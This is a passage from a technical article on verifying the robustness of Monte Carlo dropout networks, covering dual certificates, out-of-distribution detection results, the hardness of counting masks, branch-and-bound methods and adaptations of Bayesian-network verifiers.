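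Lighter dropout also makes the proof easier. With a keep probability of 0.8, dropout multiplies each surviving output by 1.25 instead of 2. The same crude interval arithmetic gives a range of $[-1,4]$ and a bound of 0.554, so decision robustness holds.

### What the mean and the range leave out

If the input region shrinks to the single point $x=0$, the four equally likely scores are $-1$, 1, 1 and 3, and the mean probability is 0.671. The best linear certificate is still 0.611, because the mean score is still 1 and the range is still $[-1,3]$. A network that gave $-1$ half the time and 3 the other half would have the same mean and range. The ranges are already exact, so improving them cannot close the gap between 0.611 and 0.671.

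A quadratic multiplier can use the variance as well. Let $w_{ij}$ be the trained weight from unit $j$ to output $i$, $z_j$ the unit's output, and $p$ the keep probability. A random weight equals $w_{ij}/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is $w_{ij}$ and its variance is $w_{ij}^2(1-p)/p$, so the variance of output $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i)=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_{ij}^2\,z_j^2.$$

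In the two-unit example this is $(1+x)^2+(1-x)^2=2+2x^2$, which is never more than 4. The mean of $s^2$ is therefore at most 5. Now consider the curve

$$q(s)=0.493+0.226\,s-0.026\,s^2,$$

which lies below the sigmoid everywhere on the loose range $[-1,7]$. The mean probability is at least the mean of $q(s)$, which is at least $0.493+0.226-0.026\times5=0.589$. The variance thus proves decision robustness with the same loose range that was not good enough for a linear multiplier.

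The dropout formulas in the paper's appendix would give a wrong answer here. The printed variance term omits the squares on the weights and on the units' outputs. The appendix also describes $p$ as the dropout probability but uses it as the keep probability. For the two-unit network, the printed formula gives a variance of 1 at every input, and the lower bound from $q$ becomes 0.667, which is higher than the true minimum of 0.611, so the certificate would be false.

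Independence matters for these richer multipliers too. Under unit dropout, outputs $i$ and $i'$ have covariance $\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_{ij}w_{i'j}z_j^2$, while under weight dropout it is zero. The appendix's formula contains only the variances, so it doesn't cover unit dropout if a quadratic multiplier includes products of different outputs. Its exponential term has the same limitation but is easy to adapt. With $\gamma$ the vector of coefficients in the exponent, the unit-dropout version is

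$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma\cdot Wz}\big]=\prod_j\Big(p\,e^{z_j\sum_i\gamma_i w_{ij}/p}+1-p\Big).$$

None of these errors affects the published dropout results, which rely on linear multipliers.

### Experiments on unfamiliar images

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on four MC-dropout networks. One was a LeNet trained on MNIST digits, with unfamiliar images from EMNIST, a related dataset of handwritten characters. It had dropout at a rate of 0.5 on its last fully connected layer. The other three were VGG-style networks, which stack small convolutions. They were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from CIFAR-100. VGG-16, VGG-32 and VGG-64 are named for the number of filters in their first layer. Each had dropout at a rate of 0.2 on one 128-unit layer just before the final scores.

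The task was to detect unfamiliar images by the low confidence they receive, even when an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$. The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) defines it as the probability that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing scores 50%.

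The worst-case AUC is the AUC after an attacker has raised the model's confidence on every unfamiliar image as far as possible. It is too hard to compute exactly, but *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) explains how to bound it from below and above. The *guaranteed AUC* uses a proved upper bound on the confidence for each unfamiliar image, so it can't exceed the worst-case AUC. The *attacked AUC* uses the highest confidence that an actual attack found, so it can't be lower than the worst-case AUC, apart from sampling error.

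These are the dropout results, with AUC in per cent and the median time per image in seconds:

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | Attacked AUC | Time for bound propagation | Extra time for the dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| LeNet | 0.03 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| LeNet | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
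| VGG-16 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 35.0 |
| VGG-32 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 64.7 | 82.3 | 40.9 |
| VGG-64 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 | 371.7 | 48.7 |

Bound propagation alone gave no useful guarantees for any of these networks. The functional Lagrangian raised the guaranteed AUC of VGG-64 from 0 to 29.5% and took about 13% more computing time. The dual needed hardly any more computation as the networks grew, but the bounds it relies on needed seven times as much for VGG-64 as for VGG-16.

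A guaranteed AUC of 29.5% means that in 29.5% of pairs, the familiar image has higher confidence than any permitted change could give the unfamiliar one. This is below 50%, so it doesn't prove that the detector is better than chance. The guaranteed pairs may be concentrated on certain images. If 30% of the unfamiliar images had excellent bounds and the rest had useless ones, the guaranteed AUC would be about the same, and the certificates for that 30% would still be useful.

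The true worst-case AUC for VGG-64 lies between 29.5% and 67.4%, so the network could be a poor detector or a fairly good one that is hard to verify. For LeNet at $\epsilon=0.05$, the attack is more informative than the proof because it lowers the AUC to 44%. This indicates that the detector is worse than chance under attack, so even a better verifier could not prove it robust.

The radius for the CIFAR networks is also very small, at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would undo the change. Feng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 in their attacks on the same dataset, about 31 times as large.

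In the VGG networks, the confidence of a familiar image is also an average over $2^{128}$ masks, and the paper doesn't explain how these averages were computed. The guaranteed AUC compares them with the bounds on unfamiliar images. If the averages came from random masks, the guaranteed AUC has some sampling error, even though each bound is certain.

All the dropout experiments concern confidence on unfamiliar images. The paper reports no certificates of decision robustness for an MC-dropout network, although the same dual applies to it. It also reports none for networks with dropout in many layers, where the ranges would probably be much wider. With a keep probability of 0.5, each dropout layer doubles the surviving values, so five layers multiply them by 32, and looseness in the bounds widens the ranges further.

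### Why the guarantee falls so far below the attack

A weak attack would make the gap look larger than it is. In DeepMind's released settings, the attack takes 200 steps and averages the softmax outputs of 50 masks, which is the right quantity to attack. But its nominal step size is 1, at least 20 times the largest radius in the experiments, so most steps will move the input to an edge of the region. For a Bayesian network with random Gaussian weights, the AUC under attack rose from 86.9% at a radius of 0.01 to 88.8% at 0.05. A larger radius can't raise the true worst-case AUC, so the attack must have missed more damaging inputs at 0.05.

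Loose intermediate bounds are another possible cause. Berrada and colleagues repeated the dropout experiments using plain intervals for the dropout layer, and the guaranteed AUC fell slightly, from 29.5% to 28.6% for VGG-64 and from 25.6% to 21.7% for VGG-16. (The paper doesn't explain why the reported time for VGG-64's bounds rose from 372 to 8,550 seconds, which is odd for a simpler method.) The repeated experiments changed only the dropout layer's bounds, so the bounds for the convolutional layers could still cause much of the gap.

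The choice of intermediate bounds matters far more when every layer is random. The same paper certified decision robustness for networks with Gaussian weights, cut off at three standard deviations, on 500 MNIST images. For one two-layer network at a radius of 0.001, the dual certified 87.4% of the images with good intermediate bounds and 63.4% with plain intervals. An attack failed on 89.2%, so with good bounds fewer than 2% of the images remained undecided. The gap was wider for the largest two-layer network, where the dual certified 42.4% and the attack failed on 74.8%. On a one-layer network at a radius of 0.025, the dual raised the certified share from 60.2% to 74.6%. Each of these runs took about 520 seconds longer than bound propagation.

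Linear multipliers probably also account for some of the gap. The two-unit example shows that they can lose accuracy even at a single input with exact ranges. The paper reports no dropout results with richer multipliers, but it includes a related experiment on an ordinary MNIST network with noisy inputs. The noise changes each pixel by at most 0.04 and has a limited spread, but its distribution is otherwise unknown. Bound propagation gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%, and linear multipliers gave 5.6%. Adding an exponential term to the first multiplier, which uses the limit on the spread, raised the guaranteed AUC to 23.2%. This suggests that quadratic or exponential multipliers are worth trying on dropout networks, where the engineer knows the distribution exactly.

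Training makes a large difference too. Berrada and colleagues chose networks whose training took no account of verification. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained ordinary networks to keep their proved confidence bounds low around unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC of one of these networks fell at most moderately when the radius increased to 0.03, three times its training value and 30 times the radius for the VGG networks. In *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*, a detector trained for provable guarantees had a higher guaranteed AUC than two rival methods had under attack on three of four unfamiliar datasets. These networks don't use dropout, so they show only that provable detection is possible at larger radii and that a dropout network trained with the same aim might do better than the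 VGGs.

### Limits and later work

Berrada and colleagues name one limitation besides the dependence on intermediate bounds. The values at every layer must stay within a finite range, which rules out Gaussian weights unless their tails are cut off. Dropout meets this condition automatically because each random weight has only two possible values.

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) removes the finite-range requirement for Gaussian weights. The method works backwards from the output and bounds the average result as a function of each layer's values. These functions satisfy the same recursion as the best multipliers in the theorem above, so the method computes piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the best multipliers instead of searching for good ones by gradient descent. On FashionMNIST, the certified lower bound was on average 93% better than with the functional Lagrangian,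 and the calculation was about a thousand times faster.

Adams and colleagues implemented their method only for Gaussian weights, but they remark that it extends to dropout by treating the prediction as an average over a finite collection of networks. This would suit a system that always uses the same 50 masks. Listing all $2^{128}$ masks of a VGG network isn't possible, so a certificate for the exact average would have to take the average at each layer without listing the masks.

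The functional Lagrangian is still available in *jax_verify*, an open-source library of verification methods, so researchers can rerun it with tighter bounds or new multipliers. As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have improved on the 2021 figures for dropout.

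## When can the masks be searched exactly?

A mask is a string of zeros and ones, so the mean prediction is a finite sum with one term per mask:

$$\mathbb E_m\big[p_y(x;m)\big]=\sum_m \Pr(m)\,p_y(x;m).$$

The functional Lagrangian bounds this sum without evaluating individual masks. If the network is small enough, a computer can add up all the terms.

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, ran every mask on every test point for networks with two hidden layers of ten units, which have $2^{20}$ masks, or about a million. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-class tasks, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. They wanted to check the usual shortcut of running the full network once, which approximates a geometric mean of the masked networks' predictions. MC dropout uses the arithmetic mean. The error rates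 of the two exact means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points, and the shortcut's error rate did not differ significantly from that of the geometric mean.

This is reassuring about accuracy, but two methods can choose the same class and still give it different probabilities, as the full network and the mean prediction do in the two-unit example.

Each additional unit doubles the number of masks. At a billion masks per second, searching all $2^{128}$ masks of the VGG networks from the out-of-distribution experiments would take around $10^{22}$ years for a single image.

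### Counting masks at a single input

The difficulty doesn't come from depth. Take two classes, a fixed input, and one dropout layer of $n$ units just before the final scores. The correct class's score minus the other's is

$$s(m)=b+\sum_{i=1}^n a_i m_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$ when the mask keeps it. The mean of $s$ is $b+p\sum_i a_i$, which takes one pass over the units. The probability that $s$ is positive is much harder to compute.

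Suppose $s=8.5-3m_1-5m_2-6m_3$ and the keep probability is 0.5. The sampled network is correct when the weights of the kept units add up to 8 or less. Five of the eight equally likely masks meet this condition, so the network is correct with probability 5/8. With more units, counting these masks becomes the knapsack counting problem, which is to count the subsets of items of various weights that fit into a bag of limited capacity.

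Counting knapsack solutions exactly is #P-hard, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time*. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each solution is easy to check, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem. *A Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Fault-tolerant Distributed Storage* (2013) notes that this hardness remains even when every item has probability one half, which corresponds to the most common dropout rate.

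Computing the mean prediction is just as hard. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that averaging a model's output over random features is easy for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. The last layer of a two-class dropout network is a logistic regression whose features are the random mask entries.

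The sigmoid doesn't make the mean prediction easier to compute exactly. Let the weights $w_i$ and the capacity $T$ be whole numbers, and set $s=M\big(T+\tfrac12-\sum_i w_i m_i\big)$. Then $\sigma(s)$ is within $e^{-M/2}$ of 1 for masks that fit the capacity and within $e^{-M/2}$ of 0 for the rest. With $M=1.4(n+1)$, the error in the average is less than half of $2^{-n}$, so multiplying the average by $2^n$ and rounding gives the exact number of masks that fit. Anyone who could compute the mean prediction exactly could therefore count knapsack solutions.

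### Approximate answers are easier

A certificate doesn't need the exact mean, only a bound on the correct side of the threshold. When the weights are small whole numbers, even exact counting is quick. The classic method, which *Combinatorial decomposition approaches for efficient counting and random generation FPTASes* (2013) describes, fills in a table one item at a time. A version for dropout stores the probability $q_i(c)$ that the first $i$ units contribute a total of $c$:

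$$q_i(c)=(1-p)\,q_{i-1}(c)+p\,q_{i-1}(c-a_i).$$

The first term covers masks that drop unit $i$, and the second covers masks that keep it. The mean prediction is then $\sum_c q_n(c)\,\sigma(b+c)$.

Real contributions aren't whole numbers, but one can round each to the nearest multiple of a small step $\delta$. Rounding changes the score by at most $n\delta/2$, and the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the mean prediction changes by at most $n\delta/8$. With $n=128$ units and $\delta=0.0001$, the computed mean is guaranteed to be within 0.0016 of the true mean over all $2^{128}$ masks. If the sizes of the contributions add up to 100, the table has 128 rows and a million columns, which a desktop computer can fill in seconds.

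With ten classes, nine such tables, one for each wrong class, still give a valid bound. A wrong class's softmax probability is never higher than it would be if the correct class were the only alternative, so subtracting the sum of the nine two-way averages from 1 gives a lower bound on the correct class's average probability.

The rounding error of 0.0016 is too large to detect very rare failures, such as one mask in a billion giving the wrong answer. Approximate knapsack counting solves this because its error is relative to the answer. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) reverses the table by storing, for each of a series of approximate counts, the smallest capacity that allows that many subsets. The weights can then be arbitrarily large. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Approximating a Sum of Random Variables* (2013)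 extends this kind of guarantee to sums of any independent whole-number variables, which covers every keep probability. The newest algorithm, by Chen and colleagues, is randomized and runs in time almost proportional to $n+1/\varepsilon$ for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. It succeeds with probability at least 2/3, which repeated runs can raise.

If a network's only dropout layer is at the end, these methods could replace sampling at a single input. They don't cover an input region, because every $a_i$ changes with the input. They also don't cover earlier dropout layers, because the score is no longer a sum of separate contributions once the masked values pass through another ReLU.

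### Turning masks into inputs

Verifiers for ordinary networks can handle regions and several layers, and a simple construction makes masks acceptable to them. Suppose bound propagation shows that a unit's output $h$ always lies between 0 and $u$. Then for a mask entry $m$ that is 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h-u(1-m)\big)=m\,h.$$

If $m=1$, the subtraction vanishes and the output is $h$. If $m=0$, the ReLU receives $h-u$, which is never positive, so it returns zero. The next layer's weights can absorb the division by the keep probability.

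The construction needs no extra layer. If $z$ is the input to the unit's ReLU and $u\ge0$ is an upper bound on $z$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+um-u)$ equals $m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The mask entry $m$ becomes one more input to the unit, with weight $u$, and the bias falls by $u$. In the two-unit example, $u=2$, so the first unit becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+2m_1)$.

Spatial dropout needs one new input per feature map, shared by all its positions. Weight dropout takes more computation, because each weight needs its own input and ReLU.

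The result is a deterministic network with two kinds of input, an image chosen by an attacker and a random mask. If the image is fixed, proving a statement about the masks is an instance of *probabilistic verification*, the problem of determining how likely a deterministic network is to behave correctly when its inputs are random.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the quickest method for such problems. It uses bound propagation to find a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the network's margin, which is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. The probability that this linear function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the margin is positive. When the inputs are independent, one can compute the linear function's probability of being positive with a table like the one above, or bound it with Hoeffding's inequality.

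Applied to masks, this gives a certain bound on per-network robustness. In the two-unit example, replacing each ReLU by its input, which is never larger than its output, gives

$$s\ge-1+2(x-1+2m_1)+2(-x-1+2m_2)=4(m_1+m_2)-5.$$

The input $x$ cancels, so the bound holds on the whole region. The bound is positive only when the mask keeps both units, so $P_{\text{net}}\ge1/4$. The exact value of $P_{\text{net}}$ is also $1/4$.

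The linear function usually gives a looser bound. Weng and colleagues tested their method on random changes to images. Compared with a guarantee against every possible change, accepting a 0.01% failure probability let them certify changes 78.9% larger for a two-layer MNIST network with 20 units per layer, but only 10.6% larger for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Tightening a loose bound requires splitting the problem.

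### Branch and bound on probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the space of random inputs into boxes. Their algorithm, PV, repeats four steps:

1. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use bound propagation to bound the network's output over each box.
3. If the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it fails throughout, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
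4. Split each remaining box in two along one input.

The true probability lies between the two bounds, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. PV accepts integer and categorical inputs as well as continuous ones. For masks, each split fixes one entry at 0 or 1, and a box with $k$ entries fixed at 1 and $l$ fixed at 0 has probability $p^k(1-p)^l$. With enough splits, every box contains a single mask and both bounds equal the true probability.

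PV bounded the probability of unsafe output to within 0.7 percentage points in an hour on ACAS Xu, a set of five-input collision-avoidance networks for drones. An earlier exact method took 4.5 to 12.5 hours on three of these networks. In a related robustness test, PV took an average of 21 seconds per problem, while an earlier tool took an average of 33 minutes on faster hardware.

Its most relevant test for dropout used only discrete inputs. The test checked a fairness property of networks with ten hidden units that predict income from one to eight census variables. Plain enumeration was faster than PV with up to three variables and slower with four or more. PV solved the seven-variable problem in under 30 minutes but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight variables, which have 2.4 billion combinations, about as many as there are masks for 31 units. The comparison is rough because difficulty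 also depends on the network, but 31 is far below the 128 of the VGG networks.

Splitting along the inputs works badly when there are hundreds of them. *BaB-prob* instead splits on the sign of the value entering a ReLU, as branch-and-bound verifiers for ordinary networks do. These are the shares of problems that each method decided within two minutes, in per cent, for networks with Gaussian noise on their inputs:

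| Network | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 784 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 43.3 | 100.0 |

Each branch created by splitting on ReLUs is a set of linear inequalities, and the method needs the probability that a random input satisfies all of them. This is a drawback for dropout, because when the inputs are random bits, computing that probability is knapsack counting again, now with several capacities at once. *BaB-prob* avoids the corresponding difficulty for Gaussian noise by estimating each probability from 100,000 samples. It also checks the estimates after every split and can stop once they pass the threshold, so its stated confidence has the same weakness as the stopping rules for sampled masks.

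No published test applies either method to dropout masks. One benchmark for *BaB-prob* lists dropout among its layer types, but its only randomness is the input noise. Boetius and colleagues point out that verifying Bayesian networks involves distributions with far more dimensions than those they consider. Both methods also treat every input as random, whereas decision robustness includes an input that the attacker chooses. The rest of this argument is therefore a derivation that no experiment has tested.

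### Splitting masks and inputs together

Divide the input region $R$ into cells $C$ and the set of masks into boxes $B$. Every input lies in some cell, so

$$\min_{x\in R}\mathbb E_m\big[p_y(x;m)\big]\;\ge\;\min_C\ \sum_B \Pr(B)\min_{x\in C,\;m\in B}p_y(x;m).$$

The sum weights each box of masks by its probability, and the outer minimum selects the worst cell. A verifier for ordinary networks can compute a lower bound for each inner minimum.

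With one cell and every mask in its own box, this is the earlier bound from the sampling method, which for the two-unit example is

$$\tfrac14(0.269+0.269+0.269+0.953)=0.440.$$

It is too low because it uses a separate worst input for each mask: $x=-1$ for the mask that keeps only the first unit, and $x=1$ for the mask that keeps only the second.

Now split the region at zero. On the right half, the mask that keeps only the first unit gives the correct class at least $\sigma(1)=0.731$, since $x$ can no longer be negative. The other three minima stay the same, and the bound becomes

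$$\tfrac14(0.269+0.731+0.269+0.953)=0.555.$$

By symmetry, the left half has the same bound. Both are above one half, so the mean prediction is correct at every input in the region. More cells bring the bound closer to the true minimum of 0.611, but only if the masks are split too:

| Equal input cells | All masks in one box | Each mask in its own box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
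| 4 | 0.269 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 0.269 | 0.604 |

Splitting only the inputs never helps here, because the mask that drops both units gives 0.269 for every input, and the bound for a box is set by its worst mask unless the masks are split too. Splitting only the masks can't raise the bound above 0.440.

A proof can sometimes cover several masks with one calculation. On the right half, both masks that drop the first unit have a minimum of 0.269, so they can share a box without weakening the bound. Three boxes per half are enough, which reduces the total from eight calculations to six. On a large network, such savings would determine whether the search finishes.

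The number of boxes an exact search needs depends on how much each unit affects the score. If a few units dominate the score, fixing their mask entries largely determines the outcome. But suppose 128 units each change the margin by 0.1. After fixing $k$ entries, the others can still move the margin by $0.1(128-k)$. Reducing this to 1 means fixing 118 entries, which could require up to $2^{118}$ boxes.

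Hoeffding's inequality works well in exactly this case, because many small independent contributions largely cancel. If the mean margin is 3, the probability that a random mask makes it negative is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\cdot3^2}{128\cdot0.1^2}\Big)\approx8\times10^{-7}.$$

A practical method might therefore split only on the few most influential mask entries and use Hoeffding's inequality or the dual bound for the rest.

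Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would divide the input space into $2^{784}$ cells, so it would be better to split on the sign of each value entering a ReLU. This is simplest when the only dropout layer comes after the last ReLU, as in the VGG networks, because the sign then depends only on the image. Each split therefore divides the inputs and leaves the mask probabilities unchanged. With dropout in earlier layers, the sign also depends on the mask, and the share of masks on each side of a split can vary from one input to the next.

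## Do verification methods for other random networks carry over to dropout?

Most methods for certifying random networks assume Gaussian weights. A Gaussian weight can take any value, and nearby values are about equally likely. Under dropout, a weight is either zero or its rescaled trained value. Some methods depend on a step that doesn't work for such weights, while others can be adapted.

### Boxes of safe weights

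Wicker and colleagues bound per-network robustness by searching the space of weights. They draw a weight vector at random, put a box around it, and run bound propagation with the inputs and the weights both ranging over intervals. If every output in the final range is correct, every network in the box is correct on the whole input region. With disjoint safe boxes $H_1,\dots,H_n$,

$$P_{\text{net}}\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^n P(H_i).$$

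For decision robustness, the boxes don't have to be safe. Each box contributes its probability times its worst result, as with boxes of masks, and weights outside the boxes contribute nothing.

When weights are independent Gaussians, the probability that they all fall within a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight, which shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. A box that extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean covers 99.7% of each weight's distribution. With 1,000 weights, it covers only about 7% of the joint distribution.

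This arithmetic casts doubt on some of the 2023 results. The paper's MNIST network has 128 hidden units and therefore about 100,000 weights, and the boxes extend 2.5 standard deviations. Even a box centred on the mean would have a probability of about $10^{-552}$, so with five boxes the formula should give a lower bound of practically zero. Yet the reported average bound is above one half for changes of up to 0.075 per pixel. The traffic-sign network, with 471,000 parameters and three boxes, has the same problem. Either the paper misstates its settings or these bounds, including the 0.81 for the 50 km/h sign, are invalid.

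Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio report in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the 2020 version had an error in this step. The code added the probabilities of the boxes separately for each weight and then multiplied the sums. Suppose there are two weights and two boxes, one covering the lower half of both distributions and the other the upper half. The boxes have a total probability of $\frac14+\frac14=\frac12$, but the code would return $(\frac12+\frac12)^2=1$. The published values were therefore large overestimates.

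Batten and colleagues also improve the search. Their first algorithm, PIE, enlarges each box in steps until bound propagation can no longer prove it safe. The second, GIE, uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that should keep the output correct. These are the average lower bounds on $P_{\text{net}}$, in per cent, with the same number of bound-propagation runs for each method and the code error corrected:

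| Network | Change per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 units | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 units | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The last row covers only the unaltered images, so even there the method proves little about a larger network. All the random weights in these tests are Gaussian.

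### What happens to the boxes under dropout

A small box around a Gaussian weight vector contains infinitely many other networks with nonzero probability density, whereas a small box around a dropout mask contains only that mask. The box therefore adds no probability, and the method reduces to checking masks one at a time. In the VGG networks, which drop each of 128 units with probability 0.2, the most likely mask keeps every unit and has a probability of $0.8^{128}$, or about $4\times10^{-13}$. A million single-mask boxes could cover at most 0.00004% of the distribution.

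A box gains probability only when it is wide enough to include both values of a mask entry. To cover half the distribution, a single box around the all-kept mask can fix only three entries, since $0.8^3=0.51$, and must leave the other 125 free. Bound propagation would then have to handle almost every possible mask at once. PIE could in principle reach such boxes, and Batten and colleagues say that it works for any distribution, but its small steps would add no probability until the box reached the second value of some entry. Choosing which entries to fix, as in branch and bound on masks, is more direct.

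Mixed-integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices subject to linear constraints, is easier to apply to dropout than to networks with random weights. Complete verifiers for ordinary networks often use it, but Batten and colleagues explain that it doesn't work directly when the weights are unknown, because the equations then multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next. Under dropout the trained weights are fixed, so the only new products multiply a mask entry by a unit's output, and a ReLU can reproduce these exactly. If the network is small enough, a mixed-integer solver can therefore check a whole box of masks without the looseness of bound propagation.

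Weight boxes also work for a short list of networks. When Wicker and colleagues verify networks trained with HMC, the posterior is a finite set of sampled weight vectors, so they shrink each box to a single point and use that point's known probability. On a collision-avoidance task, each bound took 0.073 seconds, compared with 0.544 seconds for Gaussian weights, because single points can't overlap and so need no correction for overlap. The same calculation applies to a system with a fixed list of masks, but it still allows a different worst input for each network, which is why it gave only 0.44 for the two-unit example. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the collision-avoidance task averaged 0.11, but the largest was 0.72.

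### Averaging one layer at a time

*BNN-DP*, by Adams and colleagues, averages out the weights one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, so it needs no boxes in weight space. Gaussian weights make each step easy. If the values $z$ of one layer are fixed, the input to each ReLU in the next layer is Gaussian, so the mean of the ReLU's output has a simple formula. The formula is also convex in $z$, so linear functions bound it well.

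*BNN-DP* outperformed the functional Lagrangian on networks whose weights were all Gaussian. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 64 units, *BNN-DP* certified an average radius of 0.0150, while the functional Lagrangian certified 0.0102 with the weights cut off at three standard deviations. With three hidden layers, the radii were 0.0032 and 0.0016. On regression tasks, *BNN-DP*'s bounds on the mean output were usually 10 to 10,000 times tighter. The cut-off also weakens the functional Lagrangian's guarantee, because weights within three standard deviations make up only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units.

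In one experiment, the networks have dropout in the convolutional layers and Gaussian weights in the fully connected ones. Here the functional Lagrangian certified larger radii:

| Dataset | Convolutional layers | *BNN-DP* | Functional Lagrangian, cut off at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 |
| FashionMNIST | 2 | 0.00061 | 0.00109 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 |
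| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.00019 |

*BNN-DP* was still more than a hundred times faster, taking 3.7 seconds on FashionMNIST compared with 546 seconds. Adams and colleagues attribute the smaller radii to the functional Lagrangian's cut-off, since their certificate covers the whole posterior. The cut-off can explain only the part of the difference that comes from the Gaussian layers, because dropout needs no cut-off. The paper doesn't give the dropout rate or the number of masks, and the certificates may cover a finite sample of masks instead of the full dropout distribution.

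A version for the full distribution would need a replacement for the Gaussian formula. Computing the exact mean of a ReLU under dropout is as hard as counting knapsack solutions. If $S$ is a random sum of whole numbers, then $\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(S-T)]-\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(S-T-1)]$ is the probability that $S$ exceeds $T$, so computing two such means would give the number of knapsack solutions.

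A bound is easy, however. Let $\zeta$ be the value entering the ReLU, with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta)=\frac12(\zeta+|\zeta|)$ and the mean of $|\zeta|$ is at most $\sqrt{\mu^2+v}$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu)\ \le\ \mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta)]\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+v}\Big).$$

For the four equally likely values $-1$, 1, 1 and 3, the bounds are 1 and 1.37, and the exact mean is 1.25. The variance under dropout is a weighted sum of squares of the previous layer's values, so the upper bound is convex in those values, as the Gaussian formula is. With one linear bound per layer, only the mean of each unit matters, so the dependence that unit dropout creates between units is not a problem. With several linear pieces per layer, *BNN-DP* also needs the probability that all the values lie in a given box. This probability is a simple product for independent Gaussian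 values, but not under unit dropout. No one has published an experiment that uses this bound in *BNN-DP*.

### Training for certificates and removing unsafe networks

Training a network to be easier to certify may help more than improving the verifier. In 2021 Wicker and co-workers published a training method that uses bound propagation to include the worst input near each training example in the Bayesian likelihood. Wicker and colleagues used this method to train their traffic-sign network. Without it, the network classified 98% of test images correctly, but they couldn't certify any of them. With it, accuracy fell to 72%, which is poor for a two-class task, and they reported certificates for 53.8% of 250 images. The doubts about the traffic-sign bounds also apply to the 53.8% figure.

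A dropout version would be simple to write down. Each training step already uses a sampled network, and standard bound propagation can compute its worst-case loss. Training on this loss would favour high per-network robustness, because the worst input depends on the mask. It might also narrow the value ranges that limit certificates for the mean prediction. No published work seems to have tested this on MC dropout.

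A controller that runs for an unlimited time needs a stronger guarantee, because even a tiny constant risk per action makes an eventual crash almost certain. Lechner, Žikelić and co-workers (2021) look for a set of safe weights and then change the posterior so that only safe weights have nonzero probability. According to Batten and colleagues, the method relies on mixed-integer programming and can handle only small networks.

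For dropout, the equivalent would be to discard every mask that fails verification and draw again. This would guarantee safe behaviour but change the dropout distribution. In the two-unit example, it would raise $P_{\text{net}}$ from 1/4 to 1 but leave only one deterministic network, so the outputs would have no spread. The discarded masks may be the ones whose disagreement signals an unfamiliar input, so a designer who filters masks would have to test the uncertainty estimate again.

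### Replacing the output distribution with a Gaussian mixture

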